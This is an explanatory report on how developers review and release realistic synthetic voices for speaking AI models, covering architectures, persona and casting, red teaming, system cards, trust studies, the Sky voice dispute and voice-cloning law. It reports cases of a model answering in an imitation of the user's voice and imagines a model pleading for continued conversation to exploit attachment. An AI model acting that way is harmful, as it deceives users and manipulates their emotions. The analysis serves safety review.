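# Reviewing and releasing realistic synthetic voices in AI models that speak

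## How AI models speak and what can go wrong

A speaking AI model takes in speech and answers aloud in a synthetic voice. People use them to get help while their hands are busy, to practise a language or to chat on the way to work, and businesses use them to answer the phone. Many listeners now mistake the best of these voices for human ones. Developers therefore face decisions that text chatbots never required: what the model should sound like, what character it should present, what to test before the public hears it, and when to release it.

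OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. That figure combines Voice, in which ChatGPT answers aloud, with Dictation, which turns the user's speech into text. OpenAI did not give separate figures, so the number of people who hear ChatGPT's synthetic voice is smaller by an unknown amount. The figure also leaves out people who reach a model by phoning a business. In September 2026 OpenAI opened the same technology to other companies, and in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) it quoted the review site Yelp, which uses the model to take restaurant bookings and food orders by phone from callers who did not choose to talk to an AI model.

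### Three designs

Suppose a user in a noisy kitchen, sounding tired and worried, says, "I forgot my tablet this morning, so...", pauses for a second or two, and then asks, "should I take two tonight?" How the system responds depends on how the developer built it.

A cascaded system passes the question through three models in a row. A speech-to-text model turns the question into text, a large language model (the kind of model behind text chatbots) writes an answer, and a text-to-speech model reads the answer aloud. ChatGPT's original voice feature worked this way. OpenAI said its replies were slow and stilted, and that information was lost between models. In the kitchen example, the language model would receive the sentence about the tablets but not the worry in the user's voice.

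For a reviewer, though, the cascade is the easiest design to check. It produces two texts, the transcript of the question and the written answer, and the developer can filter the answer before it is spoken, so that the user hears only what passes. In the basic form of this design, the text-to-speech model receives only text, so it has no recording of the user to imitate. The reviewer still has to judge by ear how the voice reads the answer.

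A turn-based speech-to-speech model handles the whole exchange itself, taking in audio and producing audio. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, is the best-documented example. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, states that one neural network processes all the inputs and outputs, and that the model answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person does. The worry in the user's voice now reaches the model along with the words. But the model must wait for the user's turn to end, and the system treats silence as the end. It may mistake the pause after "so" for the end of the question and start answering before the user has finished asking.

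In this kind of model, the answer no longer has to be turned into text before it is spoken. After the user and the model spoke, OpenAI transcribed what they said and ran a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, over the transcripts to find prohibited material. Most of its safety tests also scored only the words. OpenAI acknowledged that transcripts miss things such as background noises, sound effects, or a reply in the wrong voice, and it built a separate program to check the voice in the audio. The software developer Simon Willison noted in a July 2026 link-blog post that ChatGPT's voice mode had until then run on a GPT-4o-era model, so people were still talking to this kind of model two years after OpenAI published its safety report.

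A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, compared it to a telephone call and the older design to a walkie-talkie. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, processes incoming sound continuously, even while it speaks. Many times a second it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, make a small sound of attention such as "mhmm", or call on another tool. In the kitchen, it can wait through the silence, then pass the question about the dose to a stronger text model, keep the conversation going, and speak the answer when it arrives.

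*The Batch* traced GPT-Live's design to Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, and to PersonaPlex, which the chipmaker Nvidia built on Moshi and released in January 2026. OpenAI has followed the July version of GPT-Live with GPT-Live-1.1. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers have had the new version since 15 October and that OpenAI opened it to outside developers in November.

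A reviewer can still read some text from a full-duplex model. GPT-Live-1 gives developers a transcript of the user's speech and the text of its own replies. When it passes a question to another model, the answer can return as text through the developer's software, where the developer can filter it. GPT-Live-1's immediate speech is harder to hold back because the user hears it as the model generates it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The user may already have heard part of a reply by the time the system interrupts it.

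Reviewers of a full-duplex model also need to check its timing and how it divides work with other models. If a user voices a delusion and the model murmurs "yeah" to show that it is following, the user may take this as agreement, and a transcript records the word without its tone. When GPT-Live passes work to another model, the safety training that applies is that of the model doing the work, as OpenAI pointed out. Outside developers may pair the voice with another company's model, and approving the voice model then does not establish that the advice about the tablets is safe.

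### Voice, persona, words and delivery

A listener takes in four things at once, and a reviewer has to pull them apart:

- The **voice** is the sound by which a listener would recognise the speaker again: its pitch, its timbre, usually its accent.
- The **persona** is the character that the model presents, including its manner, warmth, humour and claims about itself.
- The **words** are what a transcript would contain.
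- The **delivery** is how the model speaks those words: pace, emphasis, pauses, a laugh or a sigh.

A model might tell a user, "Don't double the dose; ring your pharmacist." It could say this briskly or in an alarmed whisper, with the same words and the same voice, but the two deliveries will affect the user quite differently. If the model adds "I've been worried about you all day", its persona has changed, because it now claims to have feelings and a life between calls. The developer could also use a different voice for any of these versions.

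The distinction matters because developers set the voice and the speaking style in different places. A company that builds on GPT-Live-1 picks a voice from a list but sets tone, pace and conversational style in the system prompt, the standing instructions it writes for the model. It can therefore combine a voice OpenAI has approved with a persona OpenAI has never tested. A change of model can also alter a familiar voice. OpenAI remastered ChatGPT's nine voices for GPT-Live, so a reviewer who had approved the earlier versions would have had reason to listen again.

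Delivery can also change how much harm the same words do. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o because it considered that such content may be more evocative or harmful aloud than in writing. Some outside testers feared that false claims would persuade more people if the model spoke them with emotion. They did not measure this effect, but their concern is a good reason not to rely on transcripts alone.

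### Preset voices, custom voices and cloning

A preset voice is one the developer has made and approved, and users choose it from a short list. OpenAI created the preset voices for GPT-4o with voice actors and allowed the model to use only those. A custom voice is one the developer makes for a particular customer, usually from a recording of a real speaker. To get a custom voice for GPT-Live-1, a company has to contact OpenAI's sales staff, who explain who is eligible and how to apply.

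Voice cloning is a technique for generating speech that sounds like a particular person from a sample of that person's voice. For some systems, a short clip is enough. A custom voice for a company's spokesperson may well be a clone, and a legitimate one if the spokesperson has agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had used the same general capability, the generation of human-sounding voices, to make the voices for ChatGPT. A ban on the technique would therefore block acceptable products along with fraudulent ones. The two differ in whose voice is used, whether that person consented, and who controls the result.

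### Three risks

Impersonation is the risk that synthetic speech passes for the speech of a real person. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads a clip of someone talking and asks the model to produce a speech in that person's voice. The user could then phone the speaker's relatives and ask for money, or circulate a statement the speaker never made. OpenAI blocked this in ChatGPT by restricting GPT-4o, and later GPT-Live, to preset voices. Some risk remains because a preset voice can remind the public of a well-known person even if nobody meant to clone that person's voice.

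Emotional manipulation is the risk that a warm, responsive voice leads people to trust a model, confide in it or stay with it more than is good for them. During early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users talking to the model as if they shared a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI judged such remarks benign on their face and called for longer study. The remark is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that the model did anything to cause it. A model that answered in a hurt tone or pleaded for one more conversation would be exploiting that attachment, even if no one had designed it to. When OpenAI later launched GPT-Live, it announced longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance, meaning harmful dependence on a model for support or company.

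The remaining risk is that the model makes sounds that neither the developer nor the user asked for. In the GPT-4o tests, the model on rare occasions stopped using its preset voice and answered in an imitation of the user's. A plain cascade could hardly do this, because its text-to-speech model never receives the user's audio. GPT-4o also sometimes spoke other languages with a foreign accent, and OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety training less dependable. Noise and interruptions are normal in a kitchen or a car, so a model that behaves well in a quiet test may behave worse where people use it.

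### Red teaming and system cards

Developers look for such failures partly through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They worked from early March to late June 2024, in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, in single exchanges |
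| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, in single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved safeguards, in longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions, in real time through the iPhone app |

Moving to the real app was important for a speaking model because testers need a live conversation to find out what happens when a user talks over the model. OpenAI then turned many of the findings into repeatable, scored tests. These are necessary because red teaming can show that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how often it happens.

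For GPT-Live, the testers began with a version that had no safety training to get a baseline. OpenAI then completed two more rounds as it added safeguards. The testers worked without the outer layer of live checks so that those checks would not hide weaknesses in the model. The areas they tested included impersonation, scams, self-harm, emotional reliance and distorted audio. OpenAI did not publish the number of testers this time.

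The results appear in a system card, a developer's published report on the safety testing of a model. OpenAI collects its cards on a page called *Deployment safety*, which lists a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1. On the web page for the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI described that card as an "end-to-end safety assessment". The developer writes the card, picks the tests and decides which numbers to print. The GPT-4o card includes figures for how well OpenAI's software caught replies in the wrong voice. The GPT-Live card is five pages long and has no such figures, but it does give scores for prohibited content, on which the new models mostly matched or beat the old ones. System cards are still the most detailed public record of how a developer tested a speaking model.

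### The order of a review

The steps of a review have a natural order because they depend on one another. The developer first settles the persona and casts a voice to suit it, then obtains the speaker's consent and checks whether the voice resembles anyone else's. These steps come first because the voice can become part of the model. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4o on examples in its chosen voices, so replacing one late could mean training and testing again. If customers may order their own voices, the developer next needs rules on who may do so and what proof of consent they must give. It then tests the model, first for whether it keeps to its approved voice, then for what it says and how it says it, and last for emotional reliance and persuasion, which may take weeks of use to appear. It also has to decide how to tell listeners that the voice is artificial. The developer needs to complete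 these steps before it can decide whether to release the model, to whom, and how quickly to widen access.

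## Choosing a persona and casting a voice

A speaking model's voice starts as a written description of a character. The developer decides whom the model will serve and how it should come across, and a casting team looks for actors who sound like that. Engineers then build a synthetic voice from the actors' recordings. If the description says "warm", the casting team favors actors who sound warm, and users later hear that warmth whenever the model gives them advice, whether the advice is good or bad.

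### OpenAI's casting in 2023

OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) describes one such casting, for the five voices added to ChatGPT in September 2023. OpenAI drew up the criteria with independent casting directors and producers. They wanted actors who came from diverse backgrounds or spoke several languages, and voices that were natural, easy to listen to and "timeless". They also wanted "an approachable voice that inspires trust", and one that was warm, engaging, charismatic and "confidence-inspiring". Of the five criteria that OpenAI published, two are about whether people will believe the voice, and none covers how it should sound when the model is unsure or wrong.

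| When in 2023 | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Criteria for the voices | OpenAI with the casting directors and producers |
| 10 May | Call for talent, which drew over 400 submissions in under a week | Casting agency and casting directors |
| May | First list of 14 actors, then a shorter list for OpenAI | Casting team |
| Before recording | Choice of the final five: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky | An internal team at OpenAI |
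| June and July | Recording sessions in San Francisco | OpenAI's product and research teams, with the actors |
| 25 September | Launch in ChatGPT | OpenAI |

The actors auditioned by recording a script of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's examples are answers about mindfulness, ideas for a trip and a chat about the user's day, all of which suit a warm voice. A casting director can learn little from these about how an actor will sound when refusing a request, correcting a dangerous mistake or reading out a helpline number. A developer could easily add lines for those situations to the script.

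Before the actors committed, OpenAI talked to each of them about what the technology could and could not do, its risks, and OpenAI's safeguards. It did not publish which risks it named. That detail would be useful because the actors first recorded for a cascaded system and later did more work for GPT-4o. OpenAI pays each actor what it calls above top-of-market rates for as long as the voice stays in its products. It has not disclosed the amounts, and it keeps the actors' names private.

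The internal team that made the final choice reviewed the voices "from a product and research perspective". OpenAI did not describe any safety test of the voices at this stage, such as playing listeners a wrong answer in each voice to see how many believed it. OpenAI may have run such a test without publishing it.

Two weeks before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke directly to the actress Scarlett Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declined, and her later objection to the Sky voice led OpenAI to withdraw it. When an executive recruits a voice directly, the developer may skip the audition and internal review, so those checks need to apply to every voice, whoever suggests it.

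A casting mistake is also awkward to undo once users grow fond of a voice. TechRadar's *'I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me'* reported that users were furious when OpenAI moved to retire their favourite voice modes.

### Choices at other developers

Some developers have kept their preset voices almost anonymous. In August 2024, Google launched Gemini Live, its conversational voice mode, and included ten new voices with astronomical names such as Orion and Vega. Anthropic gave its model Claude a voice mode in May 2025, with five voices whose names, such as Buttery, Airy and Mellow, describe a sound rather than a person.

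Meta, by contrast, announced in September 2024 that its assistant would speak in the licensed voices of celebrities, including Judi Dench, John Cena and Kristen Bell. Listeners may have liked such a voice for years, but the celebrity has not checked any of the assistant's answers. Amazon faced a milder version of this problem in 2025, when it rebuilt Alexa on large language models as Alexa+. It kept a character that many households had known for years and had learned to trust when the assistant was much simpler.

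Other companies sell the character itself. The start-up Sesame introduced two demonstration voices, Maya and Miles, in February 2025 and wrote that it wanted dialogue that builds confidence and trust over time, an aim close to OpenAI's casting criterion. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious character with a score for how much affection the user has won. Attachment is part of such a product's design, so a reviewer should consider it when examining the persona, even if the voice alone would be acceptable in another product.

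### Written rules for speech

After casting a voice actor, the developer must still decide what the character may do with the voice. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the current version, dated 29 October 2026, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The revision also removed most of the detailed style guidance, according to release notes reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

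The October 2025 version contains detailed rules for speech, though OpenAI may since have dropped some of them. The rules are still useful to anyone writing their own, because OpenAI (2025) illustrated most of them with examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies.

OpenAI wanted the model to speak in any accent a user requests, without caricature. If a user asks for an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent, the model should not refuse, exaggerate the accent, or add a tortilla factory to the explanation. Without a request, it should keep its own way of speaking, so it should not adopt a Nepalese accent to answer a question about Mount Everest.

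OpenAI also addressed interruptions and background noise. If the user breaks off to say goodbye to someone else and then asks the model to go on, the model should continue from where it stopped instead of restarting its answer. If it hears a television in the background, it should not suggest that the user turn it off.

The rules on emotion are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wanted spoken replies to be "contextually emotive, as if they are spoken by a human", but it also wrote that the model "should not pretend to be human or have feelings". In one example, a user feels sad and asks how the model is. OpenAI accepted "I'm chugging along as always" when the reply then turned to the user. It rejected a reply in which the model claims to feel down too. It also rejected a bare statement that the model has no feelings, which it considered unnatural and unempathetic.

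In another example, a user tells the model that it is their favourite AI. OpenAI approved a reply in which the model calls the compliment meaningful and looks forward to many more conversations. This seems polite in writing, but with a catch in the voice it would sound like a confession of attachment, so a rule about words also needs a rule about delivery. One workable rule would let the voice express feeling about the user's news, such as concern at an illness or delight at a new job, but not about the model itself.

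OpenAI gave GPT-Live-1 the default manner of "a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". Users and outside developers could change this default, and a company building on the model may want a friend instead. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified the principles on how its models should relate to teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Models do not always follow the written rules. When OpenAI tested compliance with the whole Spec, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These scores do not measure how often a model breaks the rules for speech, so a developer needs to test that separately.

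### Human-like voices and trust

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested whether people follow advice more readily from a human-like voice. Each of their 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each description, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation that they believed came from an AI symptom checker, and chose again. The recommendation agreed with the participant's first choice in half the cases and contradicted it in the other half.

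The researchers wrote the recommendations in German in advance and had two synthetic voices read the same explanations. The human-like voice was expressive, with audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm". The machine-like voice was flat, slightly slow and artificially lowered in pitch. Both voices played at the same loudness, and each participant heard both, in separate blocks of four cases.

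Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the 324 cases where the recommendation contradicted them, but in only 1.2% of the 324 where it agreed. Agreement also raised their confidence, while contradiction barely changed it. The choice of voice made no detectable difference to any of these results, although participants perceived the two voices as markedly different. The smallest p-value for an effect of voice was 0.282, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for reporting an effect.

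This result suggests that a developer can't prevent misplaced trust by making a voice flat, since people gave up their own judgement nearly half the time, whichever voice contradicted them. It is also a reason to examine the persona, because a model that readily agrees with its users may make them more confident in a mistake, whatever voice it uses.

But the experiment does not show that human-like voices are safe. The patients were imaginary, so a wrong choice had no consequences for the participants. The participants came mostly from the researchers' extended personal networks, and they heard two or three sentences at a time from a voice they could not talk to. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so they could not measure whether a voice made people accept bad advice. With 81 participants, they could also have missed a small difference, which would affect many people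 in a product with millions of users.

Kirkland and colleagues, whose work Röthlingshöfer and colleagues reviewed, found that pitch, speed and pauses filled with sounds like "um" affect how confident a speaker seems. Participants may also have heard the breaths and hesitations as doubt, which could have offset some of the extra trust that a smooth, warm voice would have produced.

An earlier survey of voice in human-agent interaction, also covered in that review, found that people generally prefer human-like voices to synthetic ones and often rate them as more trustworthy or credible. It found inconsistent evidence on whether such voices persuade people to act differently. Dubiel and colleagues, however, found that the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices even when the options stayed the same, and they warned that companies could use this to steer customers.

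One possible explanation is that the voice has the most influence when a listener has little else to go on. Research on chatbots' conversational style is consistent with this. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews studies in which warm, competent chatbots were better at persuading people to donate to charity, and in which warmth affected trust more than competence did. Warmth affected whether people relied on an answer only subtly and indirectly, by nudging them to accept it when they were uncertain. Because these studies concern how a chatbot converses, they are more relevant to the persona than to the sound of the voice.

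A voice can also lose trust by seeming eerie. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the discomfort people feel at things that are almost human, includes a study in which Schreibelmayr and colleagues showed 127 people a video of an AI banking assistant. People who distrusted the assistant rated it as more uncanny, less human-like and less competent than people who trusted it. The comparison does not establish whether the eeriness caused the distrust or the reverse. Either way, it gives developers a commercial reason to avoid a voice that sounds almost human but has noticeable lapses.

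### Gender and accent

Listeners assign a gender to most voices, whatever the developer intends. In *Are Machines Gender Neutral?*, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green (1997) had 40 people use computers whose only sign of gender was a male or female voice. Participants judged the female-voiced computer more informative about love and relationships, and the male-voiced computer more informative about computers. The study is small and old, but it identifies a risk that the same answer may gain or lose authority with the gender of the voice, depending on the subject. A reviewer can easily check for this.

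Most voice assistants of the 2010s launched with female voices. In 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking Siri users a female voice by default and had them choose one, and Amazon added a male-sounding option to Alexa. Letting users choose removes the developer's default, though they may still choose in line with a stereotype. A business that answers its phone with a synthetic voice has to choose for its callers, because they hear the voice before they can be offered a choice. It should have reasons for its choice beyond the habit of giving service jobs to female voices.

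Accent can distort judgements of expertise too. In *Similarity Is More Important Than Expertise*, Nils Dahlbäck and colleagues (2007) played 96 Americans and Swedes tourist information in English about an American or a Swedish city, spoken with an American or a Swedish accent. Listeners rated a speaker with their own accent as more knowledgeable, even about a city in the other country, which a speaker with the other accent would probably have known better.

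Developers have two reasons to match a voice's accent to its audience. A familiar accent is easier to follow, especially over a poor telephone line, and people who never hear their own accent from a machine may reasonably feel left out. But a familiar accent can also lead listeners to credit the model with knowledge it doesn't have. In September 2026, OpenAI expanded the small set of voices available to outside developers into a larger selection across accents, dialects and languages. When it launched GPT-Live in July, it had warned that the model might have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some languages. Even after a voice is approved in English, native listeners still need to judge it in every other language the product offers.

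### Expressive or restrained

A pleasant voice becomes a safety problem when it leads listeners to trust the model more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a model gives the right opening hours 98% of the time but the right drug dose only 80% of the time. If it sounds equally assured about both, the listener has no cue to doubt the dose. A warmer voice may make the listener even more willing to accept the dose without making it more likely to be correct.

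People often signal doubt without meaning to, by hesitating when they are unsure. Adding random hesitations to make a synthetic voice sound natural weakens this signal, because the model may hesitate over an answer that is certainly right and speak fluently when it is guessing. Tying hesitation to real uncertainty would be better in principle, but the model would have to estimate its own reliability well. It is safer to have the model state its doubt in words, which a listener is less likely to miss and a reviewer can find in a transcript.

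Commercial testing tends to favour pleasant voices. To compare GPT-Live with its predecessor, OpenAI built new human evaluations of pleasantness and conversational flow. People held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with the old and new models and strongly preferred the new ones. OpenAI also tested accuracy and safety, but its announcement reported no measure of whether people believed the model more when it was right than when it was wrong. A developer that chooses between voices on preference alone will tend to pick the most engaging one. To correct for this, it could have each candidate voice read the same right and wrong answers, and reject any voice that makes listeners accept more of the wrong ones.

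There are still good arguments for expressive voices. For users who are blind or read with difficulty, emphasis and pauses show the structure of a text, as headings and paragraphs do on a page. Language learners need natural intonation to imitate. People also use ChatGPT to tell bedtime stories, and a monotone would be useless for that. Someone who has just described a bereavement may hear a flat voice as indifference and stop asking for help.

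Some of the reported benefits of natural conversation do not depend on a warm voice, though. OpenAI reported that the language-teaching company Speak interrupted its learners almost 80% less with GPT-Live-1 than with earlier turn-based systems, giving learners more time to think. Yelp noticed that callers spoke in fuller sentences. These are customers' results from a product announcement, and OpenAI attributes them to better turn-taking. A developer could keep the improved timing and still choose a restrained voice.

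A restrained voice makes most sense where errors are serious and the listener can't easily check the answer, as with medicines, debts or legal deadlines. It also suits services whose callers did not choose to talk to an AI model. Milford and colleagues go further and argue that AI for patients should emphasise that it is not human, partly because human-like designs that encourage trust may compete with the relationship between patient and doctor. Findings by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues suggest that changing the sound alone would not stop people from deferring to the advice. A restrained voice therefore needs a persona that admits uncertainty, doesn't agree too readily and refers difficult questions to a person.

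### An illustrative persona brief

This brief is an invented example for a pharmacy chain that wants an AI model to answer its phones. The developer would write the brief before contacting any actors.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Job | Give opening hours, arrange repeat prescriptions and pass questions about doses, symptoms or side effects to a pharmacist. |
| Callers | Many are elderly, ill or worried, and some are hard of hearing. They rang a pharmacy and did not ask for an AI model. |
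| Character | A calm, courteous colleague at the counter: friendly and brief, with no human name or life story. |
| Voice | Clear over a poor line and unhurried. Cast male and female voices and test them on the same script with callers from each region. |
| Emotion | The voice may show concern about the caller's situation. It shows no emotion about itself. |
| Uncertainty | The model says plainly that it does not know, then offers a pharmacist. |
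| Audition script | A routine prescription, a refusal, the correction of a wrong dose and a distressed caller. |
| Approval | The product manager proposes a voice. A pharmacist and a safety reviewer can each reject it, whoever suggested it. |

The voice must never:

- claim to be a person or to have feelings, or suggest either through a sob, a hurt tone or a sigh about itself;
- tell callers that it has missed them or worried about them, or coax them to stay on the line;
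- sound reassuring about a medicine before a pharmacist has answered the question;
- murmur "yeah" or "right" while a caller describes a dose or a plan to stop treatment;
- add hesitations or breaths merely to seem human;
- flirt, whisper or joke about a caller's health;
- change its accent without a request, or imitate the caller's voice;
- imitate a celebrity, a member of staff or any other real person.

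## Clearing consent and checking for resemblance

Before building a voice, a developer has to establish that the speaker agrees to the planned use and that listeners will not mistake the voice for someone else's. A signed contract settles only the speaker's agreement, as OpenAI learned from the dispute over ChatGPT's Sky voice.

### The Sky dispute

Johansson voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. According to OpenAI, Altman spoke to her and her team on 11 September 2023 about adding her voice to the five it was about to launch. Grantham-Philips (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson says she’s ‘shocked, angered and in disbelief’*, reported that Johansson later recalled him saying her voice would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy about the technology. She declined a week later. OpenAI launched the five voices, including Sky, on 25 September.

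On 10 May 2024, Altman told Johansson's team about the coming launch of GPT-4o and again asked whether she would reconsider. OpenAI introduced the model three days later. In the demonstrations, a female-voiced ChatGPT complimented an employee's hoodie and answered praise with "oh stop it, you're making me blush". Altman posted the single word "her" on X that day.

By 15 May OpenAI was discussing Johansson's concerns with her team. Her lawyers wrote to ask how the company had created the voice, and OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May. The next day Johansson said publicly that her "closest friends and news outlets could not tell the difference" between Sky and her. Altman replied that OpenAI had cast Sky's actress before contacting Johansson and had never intended the voice to resemble hers. He apologised for not communicating better.

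The Washington Post then examined casting documents and recordings and interviewed people involved. Its findings, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, support OpenAI on the main facts. The casting call asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45, and did not ask for a Johansson soundalike. OpenAI hired the actress months before Altman approached Johansson. Her agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. The Post listened to short recordings of her first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, said that only Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, made the final decisions and that Altman was travelling for much of the casting.

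This evidence is limited because OpenAI supplied the documents, the agent works for the actress who voiced Sky, and an audition recording doesn't show why OpenAI's staff preferred one voice to another. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain why, if nobody wanted a resemblance, Altman approached Johansson again just before the launch. But the Post found no sign that OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice or asked anyone to imitate it. The dispute also hurt Sky's actress, who wrote that the backlash sometimes felt personal because Sky was "just my natural voice".

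### Which check would have caught the problem

Checking consent would not have caught the resemblance between OpenAI's Sky voice and Scarlett Johansson's, because the actress who recorded Sky had agreed. Comparing Sky with that actress's own recordings would only have confirmed that the voice came from her.

Voice-comparison software might have flagged Sky's resemblance to Scarlett Johansson, but not clearly. At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 professional actresses, as Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reported. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were, so about a dozen actresses were at least as close. The analysis often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer, according to NPR coverage quoted in IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds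 no voice match* (2024). The expert in the IT Brew article found no match between Sky and Johansson's real voice. If OpenAI had run such a test in 2023, it might have received a list of a dozen actresses with no reason to single out Johansson.

OpenAI had reason to check its voices against Scarlett Johansson's because Altman had just tried to recruit her. After she refused, it had a week before the launch to play the five voices to people who knew her films and ask whom they heard. A developer can make it a rule that whenever a well-known person declines, someone outside the casting team checks every current and planned voice against that person's.

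A resemblance check in September 2023 might have cleared Sky, which was then reading out text in a cascaded system. Johansson complained publicly after GPT-4o had given ChatGPT a livelier and more flirtatious delivery. A developer therefore needs to repeat the check when a new model changes how a voice speaks. It should also review the publicity, because Altman's post invited the public to compare Sky with Johansson, and OpenAI then had to deny the resemblance.

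### Soundalikes in court

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a US federal appeals court held that California law forbids a company to sell its product by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice. Bette Midler had declined to sing in a Ford commercial, so the advertisers licensed the song and hired another singer, whom they told to "sound as much as possible like" Midler's record. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same court upheld more than $2 million in damages for Tom Waits, a singer who refused to make commercials, after Frito-Lay used an imitator to advertise its crisps.

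Sky's actress was not imitating anyone, but Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, saw a parallel with Midler and thought Johansson might have a strong case. No court has ruled on Sky, but Humphrey expected that a jury would first have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson.

Using an actor's natural voice may not protect a developer from a claim that the voice copies someone else's. A company that chose carefully among 400 submissions could find a soundalike without asking anyone to do an imitation. In a similar case in 1984, a New York court barred a Christian Dior advertisement that used a lookalike of Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, even though the lookalike was showing her own face.

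Two newer cases concern AI voices directly. In the first to produce a substantial ruling, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. The people who hired them through the freelancing site Fiverr used pseudonyms and turned out to work for Lovo. The law firm Offit Kurman recounts that the actors believed they were making limited recordings for research. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), they later found clones of their voices on sale as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

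The federal judge, Paul Oetken, noted in his *Opinion and Order* (2025) that some of the questions were new to the courts. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and under New York's privacy law to proceed, but dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). A claim of deceptive business practices and one copyright claim also survived, according to the actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen (2025). Oetken had not decided whether Lovo broke the law when he halted the case on 28 May 2026 because of the company's bankruptcy, and he may never do so (Bloomberg Law, *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy*, 2026). Lovo estimated its assets at about $245,000, so the actors might collect little even if they won.

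David Greene's lawsuit against Google is still pending. Greene, who hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, objects to the default male voice in NotebookLM, a Google product that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. In his *Complaint* (2026), he alleges that Google trained the product on his recordings and deliberately imitated his voice. Google says the voice comes from a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

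Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copied recordings and so belonged under copyright law. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and returned it to the California state court on 23 July 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He reasoned that copyright protects a particular recorded performance but not a voice, and that the *Midler* ruling covers voice imitation whether a person or an AI product does it. Breyer did not decide whether Google had imitated Greene. If Google did use an actor's natural voice, the state court may have to answer the question that the Sky dispute left open. Greene might then have to rely on judge-made law, because the *Midler* court read California's publicity statute as covering a person's actual voice and not an imitation.

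### Statutes in the United States and abroad

Tennessee went further with its ELVIS Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024. It protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and covers simulated voices as well as real ones if listeners can readily attribute the sound to a particular person. It can also make a company liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas.

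No federal law does the same. The proposed NO FAKES Act would give everyone the right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to an announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The bill would set penalties of up to $750,000, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*.

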